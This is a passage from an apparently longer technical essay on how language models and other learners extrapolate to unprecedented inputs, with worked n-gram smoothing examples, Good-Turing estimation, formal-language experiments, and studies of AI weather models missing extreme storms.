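A real predictor has to estimate its probabilities from a limited sample, whereas an ideal one already has the right probability for every text. When a prompt has no precedent in the sample, the real predictor's answer depends on smoothing. Neural networks smooth implicitly, in a way that is hard to observe. Older language models counted short runs of words and applied explicit smoothing rules, which we can work through by hand.

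### Three answers from ten headlines

A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose its training data consist of ten three-word headlines.

| Headline | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| radio signal faded | 4 |
| radio signal repeated | 1 |
| pulsar signal repeated | 1 |
| satellite signal repeated | 1 |
| alien story spread | 2 |
| alien story faded | 1 |

Counts alone give no estimate for the word after "alien signal". Both words occur in the data, but never together, so the ratio of counts is 0/0. The data does include "radio signal", which is followed by "faded" four times out of five and by "repeated" once.

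Add-one smoothing adds one to the count of every possible next word. The headlines contain nine different words, so the total rises by nine. After "radio signal", "faded" gets (4 + 1)/(5 + 9), or 0.36. After "alien signal", every word gets (0 + 1)/(0 + 9), or 0.11, even "satellite". This is crude but better than zero. Chen and Goodman (1998) explain in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that a speech recogniser would never transcribe a sentence to which its language model gave probability zero, however clear the recording.

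Backoff shortens the context until it reaches one that occurs in the data. Here it drops "alien" and uses the seven headlines that contain "signal", which give "faded" a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, and "repeated" 3/7, or 0.43. (Practical versions also reserve some probability for words that have never followed "signal".) Any other new word in front of "signal" would give the same result. Given the report that astronomers confirmed a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, backoff would drop words from the front, beginning with "Astronomers confirmed", until it reached a familiar phrase. It would then continue as texts usually do after that phrase, so the confirmation would not affect the prediction.

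Kneser–Ney smoothing also uses shorter contexts, but it subtracts a fixed discount from every count and gives the freed probability to the prediction from the next shorter context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, take the size of the discount from an experiment by Church and Gale, who counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire and then in another 22 million. Pairs that occurred four times in the first half occurred 3.23 times on average in the second. For every count from two to nine, the drop was about 0.75.

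In the shorter contexts, Kneser–Ney also counts how many different words a word has followed instead of how often it occurs. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "I can't see without my reading", which should continue with "glasses". "Kong" may be more frequent, but it nearly always follows "Hong", so it is a poor guess in a new context.

With a discount of 0.75, the calculation for the headlines goes as follows:

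1. *Each word on its own.* The headlines contain eight different pairs of neighbouring words. "Faded" ends two of them and "repeated" ends one. Five words end at least one pair, so discounting frees 5 × 0.75/8 = 0.469, which the nine words share equally at 0.052 each. "Faded" gets 1.25/8 + 0.052 = 0.208, and "repeated" gets 0.25/8 + 0.052 = 0.083.
2. *After "signal".* One word, "radio", comes before "signal faded", and three different words come before "signal repeated", for a total of four. Discounting frees 2 × 0.75/4 = 0.375, which goes to the probabilities from step 1. "Faded" gets 0.25/4 + 0.375 × 0.208 = 0.14, and "repeated" gets 2.25/4 + 0.375 × 0.083 = 0.59.
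3. *After "radio signal".* The longest context uses ordinary counts, four and one out of five. Discounting frees 2 × 0.75/5 = 0.3, which goes to the probabilities from step 2. "Faded" gets 3.25/5 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.69.
4. *After "alien signal".* There are no counts to discount, so the answer from step 2 stands.

Now suppose the corpus is a hundred times as long, with the same headlines in the same proportions.

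| Method | "faded" after "radio signal", 10 headlines | "faded" after "radio signal", 1,000 headlines | "faded" after "alien signal", either corpus | "repeated" after "alien signal", either corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Backoff | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The methods differ on what follows "radio signal" when they have five examples and nearly agree when they have 500. The extra data change nothing after "alien signal". Add-one gives "faded" and "repeated" equal probability there, backoff gives "faded" the higher probability, and Kneser–Ney gives "repeated" the higher probability because three kinds of signal have repeated and only radio signals have faded.

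Chen and Goodman compared the main smoothing methods on several collections of text, with training sets of many sizes. Their modified version of Kneser–Ney consistently did best. Katz, who introduced a widely used form of backoff in 1987, had concluded from one training set and 100 test sentences that his method was at least as good as a rival that blends long and short contexts. Chen and Goodman found that the rival was better with small training sets and Katz's method with large ones. These scores are all averages over ordinary text, so they give good reason to use Kneser–Ney in a speech recogniser but much weaker reason to believe that an alien signal would repeat. Backoff and Kneser–Ney both discard the word "alien", so they can't account for anything that depends on it.

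### A total for the unseen, with no way to divide it

I. J. Good and Alan Turing, working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, found a way to estimate how much probability a model should set aside for things it has never observed. Their estimate of this total, now known as the missing mass, is the fraction of observations that occur exactly once. Four of the ten headlines occur once, so the estimate is 0.4.

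To see why this is reasonable, remove one headline at a time and check whether it still appears among the other nine. For four of the ten it doesn't, so each of those four would have been new to a model trained on the rest. The full rule treats anything that occurred r times as if it had occurred

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of different items that occurred exactly r times. Four headlines occurred once and one occurred twice, so a headline seen once counts as 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 occurrences. In Church and Gale's much larger sample, pairs seen once in the first half occurred 0.448 times on average in the second.

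The Good–Turing estimate of the total missing mass is fairly reliable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the estimate to language models, cites a bound under which, with a million observations, the missing mass has less than a one in ten billion chance of exceeding its average by half a percentage point. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error with n observations is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the distribution. For ten billion documents, the typical error is at most about eight in a million.

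An error of eight in a million is tiny for most purposes but thousands of times larger than the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee an answer within, say, 10 per cent of the true missing mass for every distribution, and concludes that learning about rare events justifies further assumptions about their structure.

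Even a perfect estimate of the total probability of unseen events would leave the harder problem of dividing it among them. Nine words make 729 possible three-word headlines, of which 723 don't appear in the data. The estimate gives those 723 a combined probability of 0.4, but it doesn't distinguish "alien signal faded" from "faded faded faded", since neither appears. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many results about the missing mass concern only the total, not the probability of each unseen outcome. Statisticians call an estimator "natural" if it gives the same probability to all items that occurred equally often, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. A natural estimator would give each of the 723 headlines about 0.0006. Similarly, Church and Gale's unseen pairs occurred 0.000027 times on average in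 the second half of their text, but that average covers both sensible phrases and pairs nobody would ever write.

To predict what follows "alien signal", we need the relative probabilities of the unseen headlines that begin that way. Good–Turing does not estimate these, and Chen and Goodman note that people use it only as part of other methods. In the corpus of 1,000 headlines, nothing occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. Add-one, backoff and Kneser–Ney still give their three different predictions after "alien signal".

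### How neural networks respond to a surprising word

A neural language model gives every word a positive probability through softmax, but no explicit rule determines how it distributes probability in a new context. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) tested whether these probabilities still follow a simple pattern. They were interested in openings such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate", in which the last word clashes with everything before it.

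Bau and Andreas compared two simple guesses about the next word. The word-based guess uses only the last word, as backoff does. The structure-based guess ignores the last word and uses the rest of the sentence, averaging over words that could more plausibly have stood in its place. They then blended the guesses either linearly, by averaging their probabilities, or log-linearly, by multiplying powers of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

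For "alien signal" in the headlines, the word-based guess is "faded" at 0.57 and "repeated" at 0.43. The structure-based guess, taken from the headlines that begin with "alien", is "spread" at 0.67 and "faded" at 0.33. An equal linear blend gives "faded" 0.45, "spread" 0.33 and "repeated" 0.21, so it includes every word that is possible under either guess. A log-linear blend gives "faded" a probability of 1, because no other word is possible under both guesses. Real networks have no exact zeros, so the effect is milder, but a log-linear blend still gives more weight to words that fit both parts of the context. Unlike backoff, both blends make some use of "alien".

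Bau and Andreas trained small transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that reads one word at a time) on English, Finnish and Mandarin. To create surprising contexts, they cut real sentences short and added a common word to which the network assigned low probability at that point. They also used artificial languages in which the added symbol was impossible, so the context was a zero-probability prompt. They scored each guess by how much its probabilities overlapped with the network's.

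The word-based guess fitted well in English and the artificial languages, and the structure-based guess fitted better in Finnish and Mandarin. Bau and Andreas could not explain the difference by word order or grammar. Blending the two guesses often improved the fit substantially, and the log-linear blend was slightly better than the linear one. In English, the best blend weighted the two guesses about equally. In several cases, a blend predicted the network's behaviour nearly as well as a second network trained on the same data from a different random start. This is close to the best fit one could expect, since the second network shares only the data and the design with the first.

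Bau and Andreas also proved that a much simpler model should behave this way. The model adds separate scores for the last word, the rest of the sentence and the combination of the two, and training penalises large scores. If a combination never occurs in the training data, its score stays at zero and only the other two scores affect the prediction, as in the earlier model of news stories.

The proof works only if each part of the context is a good predictor on its own. If ε is the error from using only one part and λ is the strength of the penalty, the blend is within e^(4ε/λ) − 1 of the model's probability. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, this bound is 0.04, but with λ = 0.05 it is 1.2, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Bau and Andreas acknowledge this weakness, and also that a real network may not represent its context in such separate parts.

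Their networks were small, and the English ones were trained on only 20,000 sentences. The surprising words were also chosen at random, so many of the contexts must have been ungrammatical. In the signal report, every word fits the sentence, and only the event is unprecedented. We might still expect a network to combine what it has learned about confirmed findings and about aliens, but the experiment didn't test such contexts.

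### Falling back on the average

A network could also respond to a strange input by largely ignoring it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found signs of this, mostly in image classifiers. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, this guess is the frequency of each digit in the training data, roughly 10 per cent. When networks were shown a 6 rotated by increasing angles, their outputs moved towards this guess.

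The main tests used seven image datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. To measure how strange the test inputs were, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't, and 1 meant it always could. Higher scores generally went with outputs closer to the input-blind guess, and this held for three training objectives.

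Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how a network processes its input. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training data. A strange input matches these patterns less well, so its influence shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate. When Kang and colleagues removed the input's contribution near the end of a network, the constants alone produced something close to the input-blind guess.

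The training objective determines whether this makes a network cautious. In one test, a network could name the object in a picture or abstain, earning 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common kinds of object, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore abstained more often as the pictures got noisier. A standard classifier learns only which object is present, so falling back on a blind guess never leads it to abstain.

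One exception came when Kang and colleagues altered pictures of digits to fool a network. Its outputs moved away from the input-blind guess, although the pictures were stranger than the originals. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and had a network estimate each person's age. Its estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the outputs towards the average, as in the other tests. A strange input can therefore contain a feature that strongly suggests one familiar answer. If the word "alien" has the same effect in a prompt, a model might confidently continue with a thriller instead of an average news story.

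The evidence about text is thin, because it comes from one set of reviews. To make those reviews less like the training data, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified ones. A network is often less confident about examples it gets wrong, so this choice alone may have moved its outputs towards the average. For a language model, the input-blind prediction of the next word is based only on how common each word is. Bau and Andreas used this prediction as a baseline, and found that replacing random words during training moved their networks' predictions on the three natural languages closer to it. But a base model that continues the signal report in fluent English is clearly not relying on word frequency alone. If it falls back on an average at all, it is probably the average for some broader category, such as news about science.

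### Rebuilding ordinary answers from nonsense

Golowich and colleagues give stronger evidence about language models. They found that tables of a model's scores were approximately low-rank for models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Because of this structure, Golowich and colleagues could continue a target prompt using weighted sums of the model's scores after other prompts. In the hardest version, the other prompts were 40,000 pieces of nonsense made by shuffling tokens among Wikipedia passages. The researchers measured the total KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's own over 15 tokens.

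| Source of the 15 tokens | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum over ordinary prompts | 2.85 |
| Weighted sum over nonsense prompts | 4.95 |
| The same model at an earlier stage of training | 6.55 |
| The model limited to the last five tokens | 17.56 |
| Nonsense prompts, with weights fitted to the next token only | 14.41 |

(The figure for ordinary prompts comes from a separate set of generated texts, on which the other methods' scores differed somewhat.)

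For a prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, one continuation built from shuffled, nonsensical prompts described a transmitter that "broadcasts to Tulsa", a city in the same state. The continuation was on topic, though its grammar was shaky. None of the shuffled prompts had to be about the station, because the information about it came from the weights, which the researchers fitted by querying the model on the target prompt.

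This qualifies both of the older findings. Limiting the model to its last five tokens, which is similar to backoff, gave the worst result in the table. A word-based guess may describe a small network trained on 20,000 sentences quite well, but a larger model depends on much more of its context. The model's outputs after nonsense also can't all be the same guess regardless of input, because weighted sums of identical scores could only give multiples of those scores. The outputs might still be fairly similar, since large weights can magnify small differences.

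The low-rank structure also suggests how a model might predict the next token after a new combination of words. Golowich and colleagues prove that an exactly low-rank model is equivalent to a simple machine that stores a short list of numbers. Each new token changes the list through a fixed table of multipliers, which depends on the token and its position but not on the words before it. The updated list determines the scores for the next token. Such a machine can process "alien signal" without having seen an example of the phrase, because it applies the table for "alien" and then the table for "signal", both of which it could have learned from other sentences.

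Real models are only approximately low-rank, so this description fits them imperfectly. To the extent that it fits, their answers to unprecedented prompts are systematic, because they come from the same operations as their answers to familiar ones. But those operations were tested in training only on combinations that occurred. If people would react to a confirmed alien signal in a way that doesn't follow from how they react to confirmed discoveries and to stories about aliens, the machine would still apply the same tables and predict the wrong reaction.

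## Experiments that leave an event out of the training data

A researcher can remove every example of something from a model's training data, then see how the model responds to it. Because the researcher knows exactly what was missing, the response must come from the model's inductive bias and what it learned about other things. Nobody can be that sure what is missing from a large language model's training text, which runs to trillions of tokens and may contain something close to almost any prompt. The clearest experiments therefore use small artificial languages, mathematical functions and weather records, where researchers can find everything to remove with a simple test.

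### Prompts that break one of two rules

In the source that emits a's followed by equally many b's, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, but its completion can still make the numbers equal. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on this source and gave them eight-letter prompts that no correct string begins with. The transformers made the numbers equal in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds.

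Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, adding helpful data for one and harmful data for the other. Both reached the same test loss as the ordinary transformers but followed the equal-numbers rule at very different rates, which is consistent with the non-identifiability theorems.

The transformers' score of 43.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks beside the untrained network's zero, because some prompts already contain four a's and four b's, and a model can keep the numbers equal by adding nothing. Of the 256 possible eight-letter strings, 251 can't be the start of a correct string, and 69 of those are already balanced. If Reizinger and colleagues used all 251 as prompts, a model that always stops at once would score 27.5 per cent, about 16 percentage points below their transformers.

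Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment to six artificial languages and five architectures, with five seeds for each. They tested the transformer, the LSTM (a recurrent network that updates a memory with each token), the xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM), Mamba (another recent design, which carries a running summary of the text) and a linear model. The linear model couldn't learn the languages. For each of the other four, the table gives the percentage of rule-breaking prompts after which the model kept the rule that could still hold.

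| Language | Rule that could still hold | Random tokens | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets pair up and nest | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
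| a's, b's and c's in order, equally many of each | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nested or not | Brackets pair up | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

On a's followed by equally many b's, all four models had learned both rules perfectly for ordinary prompts. Their test losses were also close, at 0.022 for the transformer and 0.019 for the others. The transformer thus had the worst loss of the four and extrapolated best. Mamba's 30 per cent is barely better than stopping at once. (The linear model did stop at once, and it scored exactly 27.5 per cent.)

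The transformer's 7 per cent on the second language is a different kind of failure, because the model had barely learned the rule it needed to extrapolate. Even on ordinary prompts, it produced an even number of a's only 16 per cent of the time, although its loss was almost the same as the LSTM's. Transformers are known to have trouble distinguishing odd counts from even ones.

The language with three letters gives cleaner evidence of extrapolation, even though the scores are low. Its test prompts have five letters, which can't include equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, so stopping immediately never works. The transformer succeeded 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random tokens.

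These percentages are somewhat high because Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy they saw for each rule, alongside the lowest test loss. They did this because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in behaviour. As a result, the accuracy and loss in a row may come from different points in training, and the model might have done worse when training ended. This may partly explain why their transformer scored 66 per cent while Reizinger and colleagues' scored 43.7. The ranking of architectures also depends on how tokens are chosen. The models in the table always wrote the most probable next token, but when Mészáros and colleagues sampled tokens from the predicted probabilities instead, the LSTM did best.

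Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the probability of every eight-letter string during training to see the order in which the models learned the rules. The transformer at first gave all strings about equal probability. It then came to favour strings with the a's before the b's, and later only those with equal numbers of each. An LSTM went through the same stages more quickly, while Mamba favoured the ordered strings before any training. Mészáros and colleagues interpret the transformer's progress as a sign that it is biased towards simple rules, as their Solomonoff-style theory prescribes.

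The order could have a simpler cause. Only 9 of the 256 eight-letter strings put all the a's first, while 70 have equal numbers of each letter, so the ordering rule excludes far more strings and learning it probably lowers the loss faster. The plots also show only one training run for each architecture.

Averages over seeds can hide a split between models. On the first language in the table, the transformer's average was 45 per cent and the standard deviation across seeds was 46 points, which is possible only if some runs nearly always kept the rule and others almost never did. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar split among 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. Their training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary there. For "The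 dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the second gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" All 79 models were perfect on sentences like those in training, but on sentences where the two rules give different questions, they fell into two groups, one for each rule.

English grammar determines which group was right, but there is no correct way to continue "abaa", because the source never produces it. Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 people three examples of a's followed by equally many b's, then asked them to complete some strings that broke this rule. The participants made the numbers of a's and b's equal in only 42 per cent of their answers. The other 58 per cent were not mistakes, and the same answers from a network would not be mistakes either.

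### New tasks explained by examples

A function has correct outputs even where the training data contain no examples of them. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed several inputs to a hidden function with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. This task is a form of in-context learning.

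In one experiment, half of the training functions were straight lines and half were waves. The model predicted well when the examples came from either kind of function. Yadlowsky and colleagues then gave it examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave, which were not in its training data. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated the sum, but they were erratic and fitted the examples badly when both contributed substantially.

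They also tested waves that were possible in training but extremely rare, much like near-zero prompts. The average frequency was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a combined probability of less than one in ten million, so at most about 100 of the billion training sequences would have contained one. The models handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extreme ones. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that would produce such failures. Given examples of an unfamiliar type of function, the paper's GPT-2 model behaved as if it had chosen a familiar type and adjusted it to fit the examples.

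Transformers can do better than this when training covers enough of the possible tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on functions that multiply ten input numbers by ten weights and add the results. A set of weights can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested every direction. If the angle was well below 120 degrees, the model did well within the training range and worse outside it. From about 120 degrees upwards, it did equally well everywhere, even in directions nearly opposite the fixed one. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

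A Bayesian predictor whose prior matched the training distribution exactly would have failed this test. It gives zero probability to every direction outside the training range, so no number of examples could make it answer with one. The transformers succeeded because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. Those trained on a wide enough range behaved much like least squares, a standard method for fitting linear functions, which works for any direction. Those trained on a narrow range came closer to the Bayesian predictor. They beat least squares when the prompt contained few examples, but only on tasks like those in training.

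The untrained region is smaller than the threshold of 120 degrees suggests. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so about 94 per cent of directions lie within 120 degrees and more than 99 per cent within 135. Still, the most distant test tasks were about 55 degrees from the nearest training task. Models trained within 45 degrees, a range that contains less than 1 per cent of directions, also had some success outside it.

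How far a test is from the training data also matters for language. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites experiments in which the performance of small transformers held steady under slight shifts from the training data but dropped sharply under larger ones. It warns that benchmarks meant to test unfamiliar inputs may be too close to the training data, in which case a high score shows only that a model can handle a small change.

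*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes a more recent success, in which a transformer was given points from a shape and had to generate more. When the prompt contained points along a curve shaped like a smiling mouth, the transformer generated new points on that curve, though no such curve had appeared in training. As in the other experiments with functions, however, the prompt included examples of the new thing, whereas the report of a confirmed alien signal contains no examples of how people respond to one.

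### Cyclones missing from the record

For a weather model, the prompt is the state of the atmosphere, and the correct continuation is the weather that followed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested a neural network called FourCastNet this way. It takes the state of the world's atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Their data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

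A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records don't contain one. To create one artificially, Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for 1979–2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at sea level, and the cutoff was 988 hectopascals (hPa). Pressures below that correspond roughly to Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. They made five training sets, trained five models on each and tested the models on Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

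| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with nothing removed |
| All data with tropical pressures below 988 hPa, also about a quarter | Much too weak, with pressures barely below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the western Pacific | Often well below 970 hPa in the western Pacific |
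| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Often well below 970 hPa in the North Atlantic |

The random removal shows that the poor forecasts came from the lack of strong cyclones in the training data, not from its smaller size. A model trained without those cyclones could predict a storm's early growth, but the predicted growth slowed sharply near 988 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

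One test storm was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts with each type of model, starting each of its five versions from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere. Almost all forecasts from the models trained with strong cyclones in the data reached Category 5. When strong cyclones were left out, every forecast had the storm weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. All five versions made the same mistake, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

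The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A storm's path depends mainly on winds over a large area, which are not unusual, but its strength depends on processes that were absent from the training data at that intensity.

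These models' training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released as water vapour condenses, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Examples from another ocean did help, because tropical cyclones work in much the same way everywhere. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, a model trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as one trained on all the data.

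### Rain in Dubai

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 provided a real case of transfer between regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how well AI weather models had forecast it. Averaged over an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for that area in the training data. Five days ahead, two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33.

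The models could have learned this from weaker storms around Dubai, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation, or from the many equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere in the training data, which they call translocation. To separate the two explanations, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They left the records for Dubai unchanged but capped the rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

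This is good evidence that the forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but the test is harder to interpret than the cyclone one. Removing strong storms leaves a model with no evidence about them, whereas capping their rainfall gives it false evidence that powerful storms never bring more than 30 millimetres. Even a model able to extrapolate from weaker storms might learn that limit. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the storms would have cost too much, so Sun and colleagues did not do it.

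GraphCast also underpredicted extreme rain that had precedents in its training data. For the five heaviest storms of this kind in the test years, with 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, it forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of this to smoothing, since neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before fine detail and heavy rain is often concentrated in small areas. FuXi smooths more, and its forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to 44 one day ahead. A low forecast for an extreme event can therefore result from smoothing as well as from a failure to extrapolate.

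### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on naturally occurring records instead of removing events from the training data. They counted a value in the test year as a record if it was more extreme than any at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring places share the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer separate events.

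Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which calculates the weather from physical equations. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all the data for 2020, but HRES was more accurate than all of them on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

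Judging forecasts only when an extreme event has happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases where the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still performed better.

These results suggest that transfer between regions is unreliable. The records were local, and a temperature that is unprecedented in Siberia is common in many other places. The AI models therefore had examples of such temperatures, but not necessarily of the weather that would produce them in Siberia. The models' training objective might also have contributed to these results. Each of the three produces a single forecast and learns mainly by reducing average error, which encourages less extreme predictions even for events with precedents. Unlike the cyclone experiment, this comparison can't separate that effect from a lack of examples.

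Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. One, FGN, forecast storm positions better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds.

Giving a model more information about cyclones seems to help it predict their strength too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data include a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. This makes it unlikely that neural networks are simply bad at predicting strong storms, but it doesn't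 test how well they predict them without training on examples.

### From storms and strings to news reports

The cyclone experiment is more relevant to the alien signal than the string experiments are, because the event left out of its training data has a true outcome. The string experiments can show how a learner tends to generalize, but not whether that leads to good predictions about the world.

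A confirmed extraterrestrial signal would be a global gray swan, in the terms that Sun and colleagues used for Dubai, because none has arrived in any region before. Parts of the event do have precedents, since scientists often check each other's discoveries and governments often respond to sudden news. A base model could therefore describe the press conference well and still be wrong about what the public does next, much as FourCastNet predicted the paths of some cyclones but badly underestimated their strength. Fiction about first contact may help the base model no more than storms outside the tropics helped FourCastNet. It resembles the real event in the most obvious respect, but writers choose what happens next to suit the plot.

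FourCastNet was trained only on past states of the atmosphere, whereas a base model's training text includes physics textbooks, plans for responding to an alien signal and arguments about how people would react. HRES can forecast record heat because its equations still apply at temperatures that nobody has measured in that place. If a language model learned general principles from text and applied them to new situations, it might extrapolate better than the AI weather models did. It might also extrapolate worse, because no equations for public reactions are as reliable as those for air and heat, and much of what people have written about alien contact may be wrong.

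Repeating the cyclone experiment with text would be difficult. Sun and colleagues could find every strong tropical storm by checking one number, but a researcher who wanted to remove the first Moon landing from a training set would have to find all the news reports, films, jokes and school essays that mention it. If some of these remained, the researcher would not know what the model could have learned about the landing.

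None of the weather experiments involves rival explanations for the prompt. FourCastNet can't treat a pressure of 960 hPa as part of a novel or a hoax, so when it forecasts a weaker storm, the forecast is simply wrong. But a base model that continues the signal report as a thriller isn't necessarily wrong, because the report could come from one.

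## How large language models treat improbable statements

Nobody can list what is missing from a large language model's training text, so researchers test the model through its prompts and outputs. One approach is to check whether the probabilities it assigns to strange sentences are related to how strange they are. Another is to put a false or surprising statement in the prompt and see whether the model continues as if it were true.

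### Impossible and merely unlikely

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models give possible sentences a higher probability than impossible ones. For example, a doctor, a patient or even a guest could discover a cure for a disease, but a stamp could not. The sentences come from earlier experiments on human readers, and the two in each pair differ by one word. A model scores a point when it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

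Most earlier tests compared an ordinary event with an impossible one, so a model could pass just by preferring whatever is typical. Michaelov and colleagues also included events that are possible but unusual, and they varied how closely the key word was related to the rest of the sentence. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", the ending "medication" is closely related to cures and diseases, though no medication can discover anything, while "guest" is unrelated to either. The table gives the results for 40 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using endings of this sentence to represent about 150 pairs of each type.

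| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 96–100 |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98 |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99 |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79 |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85 |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43 |

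In the last row, every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Scores on the same comparison in Mandarin ranged from 22 to 50 per cent.

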